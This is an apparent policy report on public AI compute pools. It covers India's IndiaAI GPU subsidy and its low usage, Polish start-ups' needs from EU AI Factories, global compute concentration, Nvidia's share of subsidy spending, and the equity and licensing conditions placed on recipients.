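Adding the three large awards, converted to GPU-hours at normal H100 prices, brings the total to roughly 100 million GPU-hours, a little under a third of what 38,000 GPUs could supply in a year. That share is much higher than 2.8 percent and broadly consistent with the 38 percent of GPUs that IndiaAI had assigned in March.

Users may not have used all of these hours, as *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results* in The Indian Express points out. By 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng, IndiaAI had received only ₹4.0 billion from the government for all its programmes. That is less than a third of the compute subsidy it has allocated. Some bills may arrive late, but much of the subsidy had probably not yet paid for any computing.

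### Waiting for approval, and paying afterwards

According to IndiaAI, India automatically approves requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. Larger requests go to a committee, which accepts them from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. These applicants therefore wait between 15 and 40 days for a decision, or about 45 if they are ready to apply on the 26th, just after the window closes.

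Applicants must first register. According to the Takshashila Institution, start-ups need government recognition and proven AI experience, while researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers each cited at least five times) or an equivalent record. The institution suspects that this bureaucracy explains the low usage.

A six-week wait can't by itself leave thousands of GPUs idle for a year, because once a scheme is running, the projects approved each month replace the ones that finish. Delay reduces usage only if applicants give up, which they can do fairly easily. Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* reports that 74.5 percent of India's AI developers think they have enough choice among cloud providers.

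Money is the more likely obstacle after approval. A start-up awarded a million H100-hours still owes about ₹80 million after a 40 percent subsidy, and its approval lapses if it does not start within 30 days. The deadline sensibly stops companies from tying up GPUs they cannot afford to run, but it also means they have to raise their share of the money before they know whether they will get the GPUs.

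Universities have a different problem because the application process expects a project with a technical justification, while a course needs the same GPUs every week of every term. An AI association in Tamil Nadu told The New Indian Express that a typical course needs 15 to 20 research-grade GPUs, and it has applied for about 15. The pool had thousands of unassigned GPUs, and Krishnan said that colleges were failing to use a scheme already open to them, though he confirmed that no share of the pool is set aside for them.

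Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, calls academia's share of the subsidised computing "very small" in Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand*. He proposes that every research grant from the national science funder come with a set number of GPU-hours. This would save researchers a second application and give the pool a steady stream of users whom reviewers have already vetted.

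The government is now looking for more users among its own ministries. In a memo of 4 June 2026, which Mint reviewed, the IT ministry asked all other ministries to estimate how many GPUs they will need. Departments can easily inflate such estimates when they do not pay the full price.

### Leases and guarantees

The seven-day cap on leases may matter less than it sounds. The cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate described it to Singh, and Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* repeats it without attribution. Suppliers bid a separate price for one-month bookings, which would be pointless if nobody could book for more than a week, and IndiaAI's published answers for applicants do not mention a cap. The cap may apply only to some suppliers or to on-demand use.

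Weak service guarantees are a better-supported complaint. Commercial cloud companies sign service-level agreements, in which they promise that machines will work, say, 99.9 percent of the time and offer compensation if they don't. IndiaAI requires its suppliers to meet such agreements too. But Omprakash Subbarao, of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm, told Singh that the mission had not fully worked out how to run GPUs reliably enough for researchers to plan around. A start-up that has promised its customers a reliable product will often pay more for a supplier it trusts.

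### Too few large projects

In September 2025 Indian suppliers already had GPUs they could not rent out. *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (Aryan, 2025) cites an official who said that Sarvam and three other model developers occupied 8,000 to 9,000 GPUs and that there were otherwise "no big clusters of usage". The official blamed this on a lack of advanced research projects that could use so much computing power.

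This is probably the main reason for the idle capacity. Filling Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs with users who need eight each would take 512 users at a time, more than twice the number of ordinary projects India had approved by August 2026.

Subbarao also told Singh that much of the pool's hardware suits inference better than frontier training. That is unlikely to fully explain the idle capacity, since Kate reports that most start-ups requesting access want inference. Business Standard reports that about three quarters of the first round's GPUs were H100s or H200s, which are good training chips. Their spread across many data centres limits training more than the type of chip does.

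### What Polish start-ups want

European countries have built their public pools around scientific supercomputers. Users submit a job, wait in a queue and get a block of chips for a fixed time, whereas commercial cloud customers start a machine within minutes and can leave it on for years.

In *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups*, a study for the think tank Interface, Króliński and Lemke (2026) asked what this means for companies in Poland, which is preparing two AI Factories, GAIA in Kraków and PIAST in Poznań. Their ten interviews averaged 45 minutes and were with five start-ups, four industry associations and research bodies, and Cyfronet, the computing centre that hosts GAIA. Three of the start-ups work in health, one in space and one in defence.

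| Issue | Respondents who raised it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Storing and processing data in Europe | 10 |
| Cost of computing | 7, including all five start-ups |
| Security of intellectual property | 6 |
| Lack of usable data | 6 |
| Slow or bureaucratic access | 5 |
| Preference for a managed system over raw machines | 5 |
| Value of local technical support | 5 |
| Easy switching between public machines and commercial clouds | 4 |
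| Separation from other users that an outside auditor can check | 3 |

One start-up said it needed a decision within two to four weeks and access soon afterwards. EuroHPC's Fast Lane easily meets that timeline, while India's committee sometimes misses it.

Start-ups usually package their software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run on any standard cloud. If a public machine requires different tools, engineers have to adapt the software when they switch to it and again when they leave. Moving between public machines can be just as awkward because, for example, Finland's LUMI uses AMD chips and Spain's MareNostrum 5 uses Nvidia's, and each company has its own programming software. In April 2026 EuroHPC opened a common entry point to its supercomputers, and it plans to add the AI Factories later.

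Worries about data can keep companies from using free computing. One start-up attributes up to 95 percent of its value to data it collected and labelled. It bought its own machines because they were cheaper than a data centre's services and kept that data in-house. Cyfronet says it separates users' data and computing, holds recognised security certificates and takes no share of users' intellectual property. Króliński and Lemke want AI Factories to put such promises in their standard contracts. That would cost very little, and a company's lawyers cannot rely on a verbal assurance.

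A legal problem could leave half of each Polish machine out of reach of the companies it was meant for. The EU and Poland each pay for half, and EU rules already let start-ups use the European half for free. Free time on the Polish half counts as state aid, and when the study appeared, Poland had not yet settled the rules for granting it. Cyfronet expects other countries to have the same problem.

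Ten interviews are enough to identify problems like these, but not to show how common they are. If only 55 percent of Polish AI start-ups found computing costs a serious constraint, five picked at random would still all say so about one time in twenty. The five start-ups in the study were not a random sample, and all worked in regulated sectors where data protection matters more than usual. Neither factory was running yet, so they were describing a service they had never used. The study also has no figures on how demand will compare with capacity.

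### Data and people

A start-up without data cannot train a model, whatever GPUs cost. Polish respondents complained of public records scattered across separate agencies, a shortage of Polish text and a lack of staff time to clean the data they had. Subbarao thinks even 50,000 H100s could not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages.

The Indian Express article compares Sarvam with DeepSeek, whose V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on slightly weaker chips. Sarvam's award was more than six times as large, yet its models are well behind the best. The comparison is a bit unfair to Sarvam, because DeepSeek had years of experience and far more Chinese and English text to work with, but it suggests that more GPU-hours would not have closed the gap.

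India has also struggled to train the people who might use its pool. In 2024 the IndiaAI Mission awarded 150 undergraduate fellowships against a target of 5,000, and three PhD fellowships against a target of 100, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Misses Fellowship Targets and Faces Budget Cuts, Reveals Parliamentary Panel*. The ministry said few students knew about the programme. The mission exceeded its PhD target in 2025, with 199 fellows, but they will need several years to become experienced researchers, by which time GPUs bought today will be old.

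### Does Europe have the demand?

Critics of the EU's plans doubt that European companies will ever use the machines to capacity. In May 2026 Politico reported accusations that the EU was wasting €20 billion on AI computing. As Króliński and Lemke describe the argument, few European companies are training frontier language models, so there will be few customers for large public clusters. Those that do may not want public machines. France's Mistral, for example, has borrowed $830 million for its own data centre.

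Króliński and Lemke reply that the critics are looking at the wrong companies. None of the five start-ups they interviewed mainly builds large language models, but four wanted public GPUs mainly for training. They need specialised models for medicine or space that they can't buy. An AI Factory would let them train those models without giving up shares to investors, which is especially useful in Poland, where venture capital is scarce.

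This is a good defence of modest AI Factories with short application forms and helpful engineers, but a weaker one of the gigafactories. The smallest planned site would start with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, or about 219 million GPU-hours a year. If public buyers took a third of that, they would have to make nearly 1,500 awards of Fast Lane's maximum size every year to use their share of just one of the seven sites. The Polish respondents saw gigafactories as extra capacity and did not consider access to them a priority.

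Inference could use much more of the idle capacity. One Polish founder called it the most expensive part of the work, and the EU's revised rules of January 2026 define a gigafactory as a facility for large-scale inference as well as development. But another founder would leave inference to the commercial clouds, which have data centres close to customers worldwide. Most of the applied start-ups would probably accept an American provider if it kept their data in Europe, let them keep their intellectual property and allowed independent audits. A gigafactory would have to compete for their business on price and service.

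## Whether public pools reduce concentration

AI development depends on a few chip designers (led by Nvidia), a few large cloud companies, and a few laboratories with the most capable models. A public pool can affect each group differently. It can give a start-up an alternative to Amazon's cloud while passing most of the money to Nvidia, or strengthen one national laboratory while weakening its domestic competitors.

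### How the pools compare in size

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied who owns the largest AI machines. They compiled data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, existing lists and web searches. A system qualified if it could train large models on a single campus and, when it started up, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading machine. They classed each owner as private, public (a government or university) or mixed. A private project counted as mixed if a government provided more than a quarter of its funding.

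Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The performance of governments' leading machines grew 1.9-fold a year, but that of companies' leading machines grew 2.7-fold. In 2019 the top system was Summit, at an American government laboratory, with about 28,000 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000.

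The 15 percent figure probably overstates the public share, because governments publicise their machines more than companies do. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. If they found every public machine and missed only private ones, the public share was between 1.5 and 3 percent.

Newer estimates start from chip sales, which avoids some of this problem. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures measure ownership, but the biggest users often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so Epoch AI estimates their use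 separately in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The table compares public pools with these companies in H100 equivalents, a measure of peak arithmetic speed. It also compares each with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Holder | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, owned (end of 2025) | 5 million | 25 percent |
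| OpenAI, used (December 2025) | 1.74 million | 8.7 percent |
| Anthropic, used (December 2025) | 1.19 million | 6 percent |
| All seven EU gigafactories, minimum size after expansion | 600,000 | 3 percent |
| South Korea, planned for 2027 | 54,000 | 0.3 percent |
| India, on offer (June 2026) | 45,000 | 0.2 percent |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.03 percent |
| US NAIRR (August 2025) | 5,000 | 0.03 percent |

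The Indian figure is calculated as if every chip were an H100, although the pool mixes faster and slower ones. The five existing or planned national pools and machines at the bottom add up to about 0.7 percent of the total. This overstates their share, because it includes some chips that will arrive in 2027 but compares them with the world's stock in 2025.

The total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a public pool that stayed the same size lost about two thirds of its share. If the stock only doubled each year from now on, it would reach 160 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028, when the first gigafactories might be open. Their combined first-phase minimum of 220,000 would be 0.14 percent of that total.

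*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute. They could therefore change what a European start-up can rent while making almost no difference to the global ranking.

### Most of the chip money goes to Nvidia

Companies offered 18,693 GPUs in India's first round, and 12,896 of them (69 percent) were Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's share of the money was probably higher, because an hour on an H100 costs about twice as much as an hour on an entry-level chip, and many of the cheaper chips were also Nvidia's.

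The cost of Colossus's hardware gives a rough idea of how much of a GPU-hour's price goes to the chip maker. The hardware cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. If four fifths of that goes to Nvidia, it receives $28,000 per chip. An Indian supplier that rents out an H100 around the clock for five years at the monthly bid price earns about $64,000, so Nvidia's share is 44 percent. If the supplier rents it out only 70 percent of the time, Nvidia's share rises to 63 percent.

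India had committed ₹12.75 billion in computing subsidies by early October 2026. If about nine tenths of that pays for Nvidia hardware, roughly ₹5 to 7 billion ($55 million to $80 million) goes towards Nvidia chips. Most of the first-round GPUs were running before the subsidised users arrived, so much of this money covers purchases that suppliers had already made. The subsidy also makes future orders less risky.

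This money hardly affects Nvidia's position. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, it ships as many in about ten hours as India's first round offered.

The sums are larger in Europe. Public money for the gigafactories can cover at most 34 percent of the cost of computing equipment. If chips make up four fifths of that cost, about €8 billion of the €10 billion in public money will pay for chips, nearly all of them American. As a follow-up to the EU–US trade deal, the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can get the hardware they need, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

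Including AMD and Qualcomm gives bidders some choice, but AMD is far behind Nvidia and Qualcomm is a newcomer to this market. Voronoi puts Nvidia's share of the compute shipped in late 2025 at 65.5 percent, with Google second. That figure understates Nvidia's share of what outside buyers can get, because Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres. Excluding those two and China's Huawei, Nvidia's share is 93 percent and AMD has the rest.

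Researchers also stay with Nvidia out of habit, because they write their programs for its software and switching takes work. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a venture capital firm, projects that Nvidia's chips will account for about 91 percent of the chip citations it tracks this year. When a public pool is full of Nvidia chips, more students learn to use Nvidia's tools.

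A public buyer is nonetheless well placed to support a rival to Nvidia. Finland's LUMI runs on AMD chips, and India's bidders also offered AMD and Intel chips. Scientists will sometimes rewrite their software for a different chip in exchange for free computing time, which a company with a deadline cannot easily do. Purchasing rules can also help, as in the gigafactory tender, which adjusts hourly prices for performance so that a slower but much cheaper chip can win. India's lowest-bid system, by contrast, compares suppliers of the same chip, which puts pressure on cloud firms' margins but little on Nvidia's.

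The EU is also trying to create its own suppliers. Ceccarelli (2026) says that virtually all AI chips in European data centres come from a few non-EU companies. This Commission presentation, *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, describes a contest in which up to ten European designs that already exist in silicon receive up to €1 million each in EU money, and a group of buyers tests them all on the same tasks. The best performers then compete for about €60 million to build complete racks, and the buyers have €70 million to purchase and test the winning systems.

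With national contributions, the contest could reach €280 million, about one thirtieth of the public money that might pay for gigafactory chips. It is well designed for its size, because customers choose the tests and have money to buy what passes. But it will run for about three and a half years from early 2027, so the first gigafactories will probably have ordered their chips long before it produces a proven alternative.

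### Clouds

Empanelment brought business to Indian companies in a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. Yotta accounted for 9,216 of the roughly 14,000 GPUs that companies agreed to provide at the lowest bid price in the first round, while Amazon's partners accounted for only a small part. Paying all approved firms the same price also gives newcomers customers they might otherwise struggle to win.

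The gains were very uneven, however. A young cloud company that borrows at a high interest rate finds it harder to accept the lowest bid than a large group that can wait years for a profit. India's new five-year purchase guarantee could help more, because a small firm can show it to a bank when seeking a loan. It will do little for competition if the ministry awards most of the 10,000 new GPUs to one or two bidders, though large training runs are a reason to concentrate them. Japan chose to build up one domestic provider, giving Sakura Internet more than two thirds of its cloud support.

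In Europe, the companies preparing gigafactory bids are mostly established telecoms groups. Telia's consortium in the Nordic and Baltic countries also includes two newer AI cloud companies, Nscale of Britain and Verda of Finland, according to TelecomTV. A telecoms group can be powerful in its home market but small in cloud computing, so the subsidy could reduce Amazon's dominance in the cloud while strengthening a telecoms incumbent.

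Donations of cloud credits in the United States tend to increase concentration. When a cloud company gives NAIRR researchers credits for its own services, they learn its tools and store their data with it, so they may later pay to stay. The credits do help people who would otherwise have no GPUs.

A new domestic cloud may not stay independent of the leading laboratories either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Even leaving out the Colossus 2 capacity, that is at most $5.70 per H100-hour, compared with India's monthly bid price of about $1.45. Indian suppliers can now sell abroad, and the gigafactories must find private customers for roughly two thirds of their capacity. The laboratories whose lead prompted the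 public spending could easily end up renting some of the GPUs it supports.

### Rivals, specialists or champions

At current scales, subsidised developers will not soon rival the leading laboratories. OpenAI's December 2025 computing capacity could supply the 17.9 million GPU-hours awarded to Sarvam in about ten hours, and BharatGen's much larger award in between one and a half and three days. South Korea's planned national project is more ambitious, with 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. Even if each did the work of ten H100s, the project would have about 6 percent of OpenAI's December 2025 capacity.

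Comparing total capacity exaggerates the gap somewhat. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and much of the rest went on experiments. A newcomer can also copy published methods. But it has to keep paying for new models, which one large award does not cover.

Specialist models are a more realistic goal. A company making a speech model for a minor language or a model for medical images needs thousands or hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and the big laboratories may not serve its market. A subsidy can add a seller where there were none, or give buyers an alternative to a single foreign company. The new seller's position is fragile, because the next general model from a big laboratory may do the same job well enough.

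Several governments are instead backing national champions. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite the Indian news site ThePrint, which analysed 304 approvals on the national portal up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals for foundation-model builders accounted for ₹10.58 billion, or 83 percent of the committed subsidy. Government departments and state companies had 12.5 percent, and researchers and students had 0.8 percent. That leaves less than 4 percent for everyone else, including start-ups that adapt existing models.

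The average foundation-model approval was worth ₹661 million, and the average of all the others ₹7.5 million. The difference partly reflects the cost of pretraining, but it still matters when the two kinds of company compete in the same market. A start-up selling speech recognition to Indian banks pays at least 60 percent of its GPU costs, and a foundation-model company with free GPUs can undercut it. Investors may also take the government's choice as a sign of which company will win.

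A champion can also help other companies by releasing a good Indian-language model that anyone can adapt, which would let a start-up skip most of the training. The effect on competition depends on what the champion sells. It saves smaller firms money by supplying base models, but if it also sells finished products to banks and hospitals, it competes with its own customers and knows a lot about their costs.

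Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, who want India to build a wider industry, ask why the country does not have hundreds of start-ups that test and monitor AI services for security, given the strong demand they see. They describe criminal marketplaces that sell prompts and answers stolen from AI providers for about $1,000 a terabyte, some of which contain passwords and details of banks' internal networks. The distribution of GPU-hours is a weak explanation for the shortage of such companies, because a security company mainly needs skilled staff and customers willing to let it inspect their systems, which more GPUs would not provide.

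### Who captures the subsidy

A subsidy for developers may end up going to cloud companies. Suppose a city has 1,000 GPUs, all rented at ₹100 an hour, and the state begins to pay 40 percent of every bill. If nobody can add GPUs, developers bid against each other until the price reaches about ₹167. After the subsidy, they still pay ₹100 an hour for the same number of hours, so the GPU owners receive the whole subsidy.

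If cloud companies can instead add as many GPUs as they like at the same cost, competition keeps the price at ₹100. Developers pay ₹60 and use more hours. Most cases fall in between, and for a small subsidy

developers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where an elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1 percent change in price. If a 1 percent higher price brings out 0.5 percent more GPU-hours, and a 1 percent lower price makes developers want 1 percent more, developers keep a third of the subsidy.

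Chip supply is nearly fixed over a few months because factories and data centres take much longer to build. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that supply was tight and GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent that year, and it thought purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Over several years supply responds strongly to demand, as its tripling in 2025 shows.

A national pool is too small a part of the world market to move the global price much, so its users can keep most of the benefit even when supply is tight, while buyers elsewhere get slightly fewer GPUs. Users keep less of the benefit if they must rent from providers inside the country. For example, a voucher that developers can spend only at three local data centres could quickly raise those centres' prices.

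In principle, fixed prices let eligible developers keep the discount, because an Indian supplier cannot respond to the subsidy by raising its price to ₹167. But if the supplier gives its best GPUs to foreign customers who pay more, the discount applies to machines that developers cannot get. State ownership protects users better because the operator has no reason to sell to the highest bidder. Nvidia still gets its share under state ownership, since the taxpayer has already paid the market price for the chips.

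### When the seller also owns the model

The division is more complicated when the company selling the computing also owns the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses this case mathematically. One provider owns a foundation model, and two firms adapt it and compete for the same customers. The paper's example is OpenAI with two makers of legal assistants, Harvey and Thomson Reuters.

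The provider first sets a price for fine-tuning, *p*F, and another for inference, *p*I. Each firm then chooses how much data, *V*, to use for fine-tuning. The quality of its product is α + *V*, where α is the quality of the unaltered model. The firms see each other's quality and set their prices, and finally customers decide what to buy. Demand for firm 1 is

*d*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ − θp(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *q*₁ + θq(*q*₁ − *q*₂),

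where *p* is a product's price, *q* its quality, and θp and θq measure how readily customers switch for a lower price or better quality.

Preparing the data costs the firm *c*V × *V*², and the computing costs the provider *c*F × *V*². Both costs rise faster than the amount of data. The profits are

firm: (*p* − *p*I) × *d* − *p*F × *V* − *c*V × *V*²

provider: the sum, over both firms, of *p*I × *d* + *p*F × *V* − *c*F × *V*².

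The state pays a share *x* of the provider's computing bill. The provider then lowers its fine-tuning price, the firms use more data, and their products improve. Consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to customers and what they pay, rises at any subsidy rate.

Whether the gain is worth the money is a stricter test. Qian and colleagues call a subsidy cost-effective if consumers gain more than the state spends, and prove that this is possible only if

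*c*F + 2*c*V < ĉ,

where the limit ĉ depends on how strongly the firms compete. When data is expensive to prepare, cheaper computing persuades firms to add little of it, and the state mostly pays for fine-tuning that would have happened anyway. The rate matters too. The net benefit rises with the subsidy up to a point, then falls and eventually becomes negative. Two passages of policy advice in the paper reverse the cost condition and recommend subsidies where costs are high, which contradicts its own proof.

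An example with made-up numbers shows how the gains are divided. If θp and θq are both 1, α is 0 and *c*F is 0.3, the limit ĉ is about 1.87. When *c*V is 0.6, a 25 percent subsidy leads the provider to cut its fine-tuning price by 23 percent. The firms use 9 percent more data and charge their customers 1.5 percent more for the better products.

| Cost of preparing data (*c*V) | Subsidy rate | Consumers' gain per 100 of subsidy | Provider's gain | Gain of the two firms together |
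|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 percent | 106 | 91 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 50 percent | 99 | 83 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 25 percent | 94 | 94 | 34 |

Only the first subsidy passes the test. But in all three cases, the provider gains nearly as much as the state spends, and far more than the firms the subsidy was meant to help. The total gains exceed the subsidy because the provider's prices had led to too little fine-tuning before the subsidy.

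If the test also counted profits, all three subsidies would be worthwhile. A government would have to decide whether it cares about those profits, and India or Poland might reasonably ignore them if the provider is an American company. A subsidy can even leave the firms doing the fine-tuning worse off when computing is very expensive, because it saves them little on fine-tuning while they spend more on data and the provider charges them more for inference.

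The result that the provider always gains depends on the provider having no competitor. The model fixes the number of firms at two, so it cannot show whether a subsidy would help a third one start, and helping new firms start is one of the main reasons for a public pool. The model also assumes that the provider has no computing cost for inference and can buy unlimited chips.

It fits some Chinese schemes reasonably well. Beijing spends ¥100 million a year on computing subsidies that cover up to 30 percent of costs, and Shenzhen ¥500 million on subsidies of up to 50 percent. It fits Isambard-AI badly, because a start-up that adapts an open-weight model on a public supercomputer pays no fine-tuning fee and can then run the model on whichever cloud is cheapest. Even if the start-up prefers OpenAI's model, that option limits what OpenAI can charge.

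### Pools or competition law?

The best argument for public pools as competition policy is that they let start-ups refuse a cloud provider's terms. Google and Amazon rent GPUs to start-ups while developing models of their own, so a start-up may have to buy its most important input from a competitor. A public pool can help without holding half the market, provided it has enough capacity for a promising company to build its first good model and negotiate with cloud providers afterwards. Smaller developers also still have a large market to operate in, since most of the world's AI compute was outside the five leading laboratories at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

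The state can also bargain on behalf of thousands of small users who have no influence on their own, as India did in its first round. A pool also trains engineers, some of whom will start companies or work for small ones. These benefits can arrive within a year or two, whereas a competition case against a large technology company can last a decade.

Competition lawyers can reply that a pool addresses a shortage of money, when the problem is the conduct of dominant firms. If a cloud company charges customers heavily to move their data, or offers discounts only to those who buy everything from it, free GPU-hours for 200 start-ups do not help its other customers. A rule against such practices protects all customers and costs the state little. The EU's Data Act, for example, requires cloud companies to phase out fees for switching to a rival. Authorities can also examine exclusive supply deals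 and cloud companies' investments in the laboratories that rent from them.

Qian and colleagues give this view some support. In their model, making it easier for customers to compare product quality always raises consumer surplus, without any subsidy. The US Federal Trade Commission took a measure of this kind when it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" that could not do what it promised. But in the same model, stronger competition over quality always reduces the two firms' profits and raises those of the dominant provider. A policy can therefore give customers better products without reducing concentration, while making the dominant provider richer.

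Legal remedies also have limits. A right to switch clouds is of little use if no other cloud has GPUs available, and no European or Indian authority can order Nvidia's suppliers to make more chips. Cloud rules and public pools work better together, since the rules make it easier for customers to leave a provider and a pool gives some of them an alternative.

Governments mostly publish counts of GPUs, awards and users, which cannot show whether a pool has made a market more competitive. That would take evidence that more companies started, raised money and released products than would have done so without the pool. Britain's ballot for cloud credits could provide part of this evidence, because researchers can compare the winners with the losers. But if the winners grow by taking customers from the losers, the gap between them will look like a success even though the number of viable companies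 stays the same. Researchers would therefore also have to follow the whole market, including firms that never applied.

Unlike most existing pools, one designed mainly for competition would cap the share of GPUs that any one supplier provides, support several developers in the same market, and pay for software that runs on more than one make of chip. These measures make large training runs harder. A government that follows the South Korean companies' advice to pool resources has to give up some domestic competition to build a developer that can compete better internationally.

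## What recipients must give in return

Developers who receive public GPU-hours usually have to meet conditions, even when the hours are free. A developer may have to give the state a claim on its shares, publish what it learns or keep its research in the country. Very few of the conditions concern what the finished model can do.

### Shares in the company

India's foundation-model developers give up part of their ownership. The call for proposals opened on 30 January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*, the agency planned to start with grants or computing credits, paid out as developers reached agreed milestones, and to take shares later in return for further funding. With Sarvam, however, the government took convertible debentures, which can become shares, in return for the computing itself. In June 2026, Free Press Journal's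 *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported an official as saying that the state had to get some value back for its support.

The debentures were due to convert during Sarvam's $300 million funding round, but it is unclear whether they have. Nvidia later led a $75 million extension of the round. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* gives the resulting stakes of the founders (over 38 percent together), HCL Technologies (9.95 percent), Nvidia (1.66 percent) and the investment firm Glade Brook (1.33 percent). It mentions no government stake, but the list is incomplete, so the government may already hold a small one.

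The size of the state's claim is uncertain too. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar wrote in November that about 20 start-ups had received a 40 percent discount, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU* (2026). That is hard to square with Soket's finances, which suggest that the state pays nearly the whole bill. One arrangement would fit both: the state pays 40 percent as a subsidy and takes debentures for the other 60 percent. In Sarvam's case the debentures would then be worth ₹1.48 billion, or about 1 percent of the company at the price that Nvidia paid, which is the estimate in Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*

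Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, told Mint that the government's investment in the company will convert into shares at a discount to the price that investors pay in the next funding round. If the discount is 20 percent, the state will receive shares worth about $26 million. Early investors commonly get such a discount because they took the risk of investing before the company was valued. Soket hopes to raise $250 million to $300 million within a couple of months, so its debt to the state could convert into shares before Sarvam's does.

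When the UK's Sovereign AI fund awarded computing time to its first six start-ups, the government announced that the fund would get a right of first refusal on future investments in "a number of" them. This usually means that if an outside investor offers £5 million for a tenth of a company, the fund can invest the £5 million itself on the same terms. The announcement did not say which start-ups this covers or how long the right lasts.

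Under the British option, a start-up gives up no shares today, and the state must pay the market price if it exercises the option. However, outside investors may hesitate to spend weeks examining a company if the government can then take the deal. India's method gives the taxpayer a return on support already provided, but it dilutes the founders' stakes.

Indian technologists disagree about whether the state should own such shares. Amit Ranjan, who co-founded the government's digital document service DigiLocker, told Hindustan Times that a stake would be nothing new, because the state already owns parts of start-ups through its development bank. Harish Mehta, a founder of the software industry's trade body, objected that a language model is unlike a road or an airport because much of its value lies in the researchers who keep improving it, and they can leave. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the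 company AI & Beyond, told Raj that state equity can make sense where access to scarce computing removes much of a company's risk, but "should be the exception, not the model".

A 1 percent holding in Sarvam makes little financial difference to the state. If Sarvam doubled in value to $3 billion, the state would gain $15 million, about 3 percent of the IndiaAI Mission's computing budget. The holding also gives the state little influence over how Sarvam tests or releases its models. It could create a conflict of interest, though, because the ministry that owns the shares also decides which of Sarvam's competitors get GPUs.

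### Who owns the model, and who can use it

Recipients generally keep their intellectual property. Under IndiaAI's call, much of which the Indian newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted, the developer owns the model and the government receives a perpetual licence to use it for public purposes. The government told parliament in August 2026 that the 20 selected applicants would keep their rights, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*. Developers may also charge for their models. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* quoted Abhishek Singh, the official then answering questions about the call, as saying the government would keep "full autonomy" to use a model "for public good".

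The value of that licence depends on details that the call leaves open. If the government receives the model's parameters, it can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes. If it receives only the right to send questions to the developer's service, someone still has to pay for the inference. The call also does not specify whether the licence covers later versions, which matters because a model from 2026 will be of little use to a ministry in 2031.

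India's call does not require recipients to release their models openly. The trade publication article *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* nonetheless described Sarvam's project as an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, and Sarvam released one with 105 billion in February 2026. Soket published the parameters of EKA-1 in December. The companies' individual agreements may have required this, or the companies may have wanted other developers to adopt their models.

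Britain's rules sound much stricter. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which every user of Isambard-AI accepts, ban commercial use and require users to make all results freely available "for wider societal benefit". The university's *Schedule 1*, which passes on the government's grant terms, lets whoever creates intellectual property keep it, but requires users to share useful results with the public and bans research for "private or commercial consumption or gain".

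These rules are hard to reconcile with Britain's support for start-ups. UKRI (2025) describes its Rapid Access route as support for AI products "prior to market launch". According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, companies the fund backs receive time on the same machine. A right of first refusal would be worthless if those companies could never profit from their work.

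The standard terms probably allow a company to use Isambard-AI to develop a product but not to serve paying customers. Start-ups may also have separate contracts, since the university can agree to some exceptions in writing. The standard terms do not define "results", so it would be hard to say whether a company had broken the rules if it published a scientific paper but kept its trained model secret.

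EuroHPC has usually required companies to publish their results in return for free time on its supercomputers. The duties in its summary for AI Factory users are lighter. Users generally have to acknowledge the machine in related publications, help with events that publicise the results, and submit a report when their award ends. Individual calls for applications can add other requirements.

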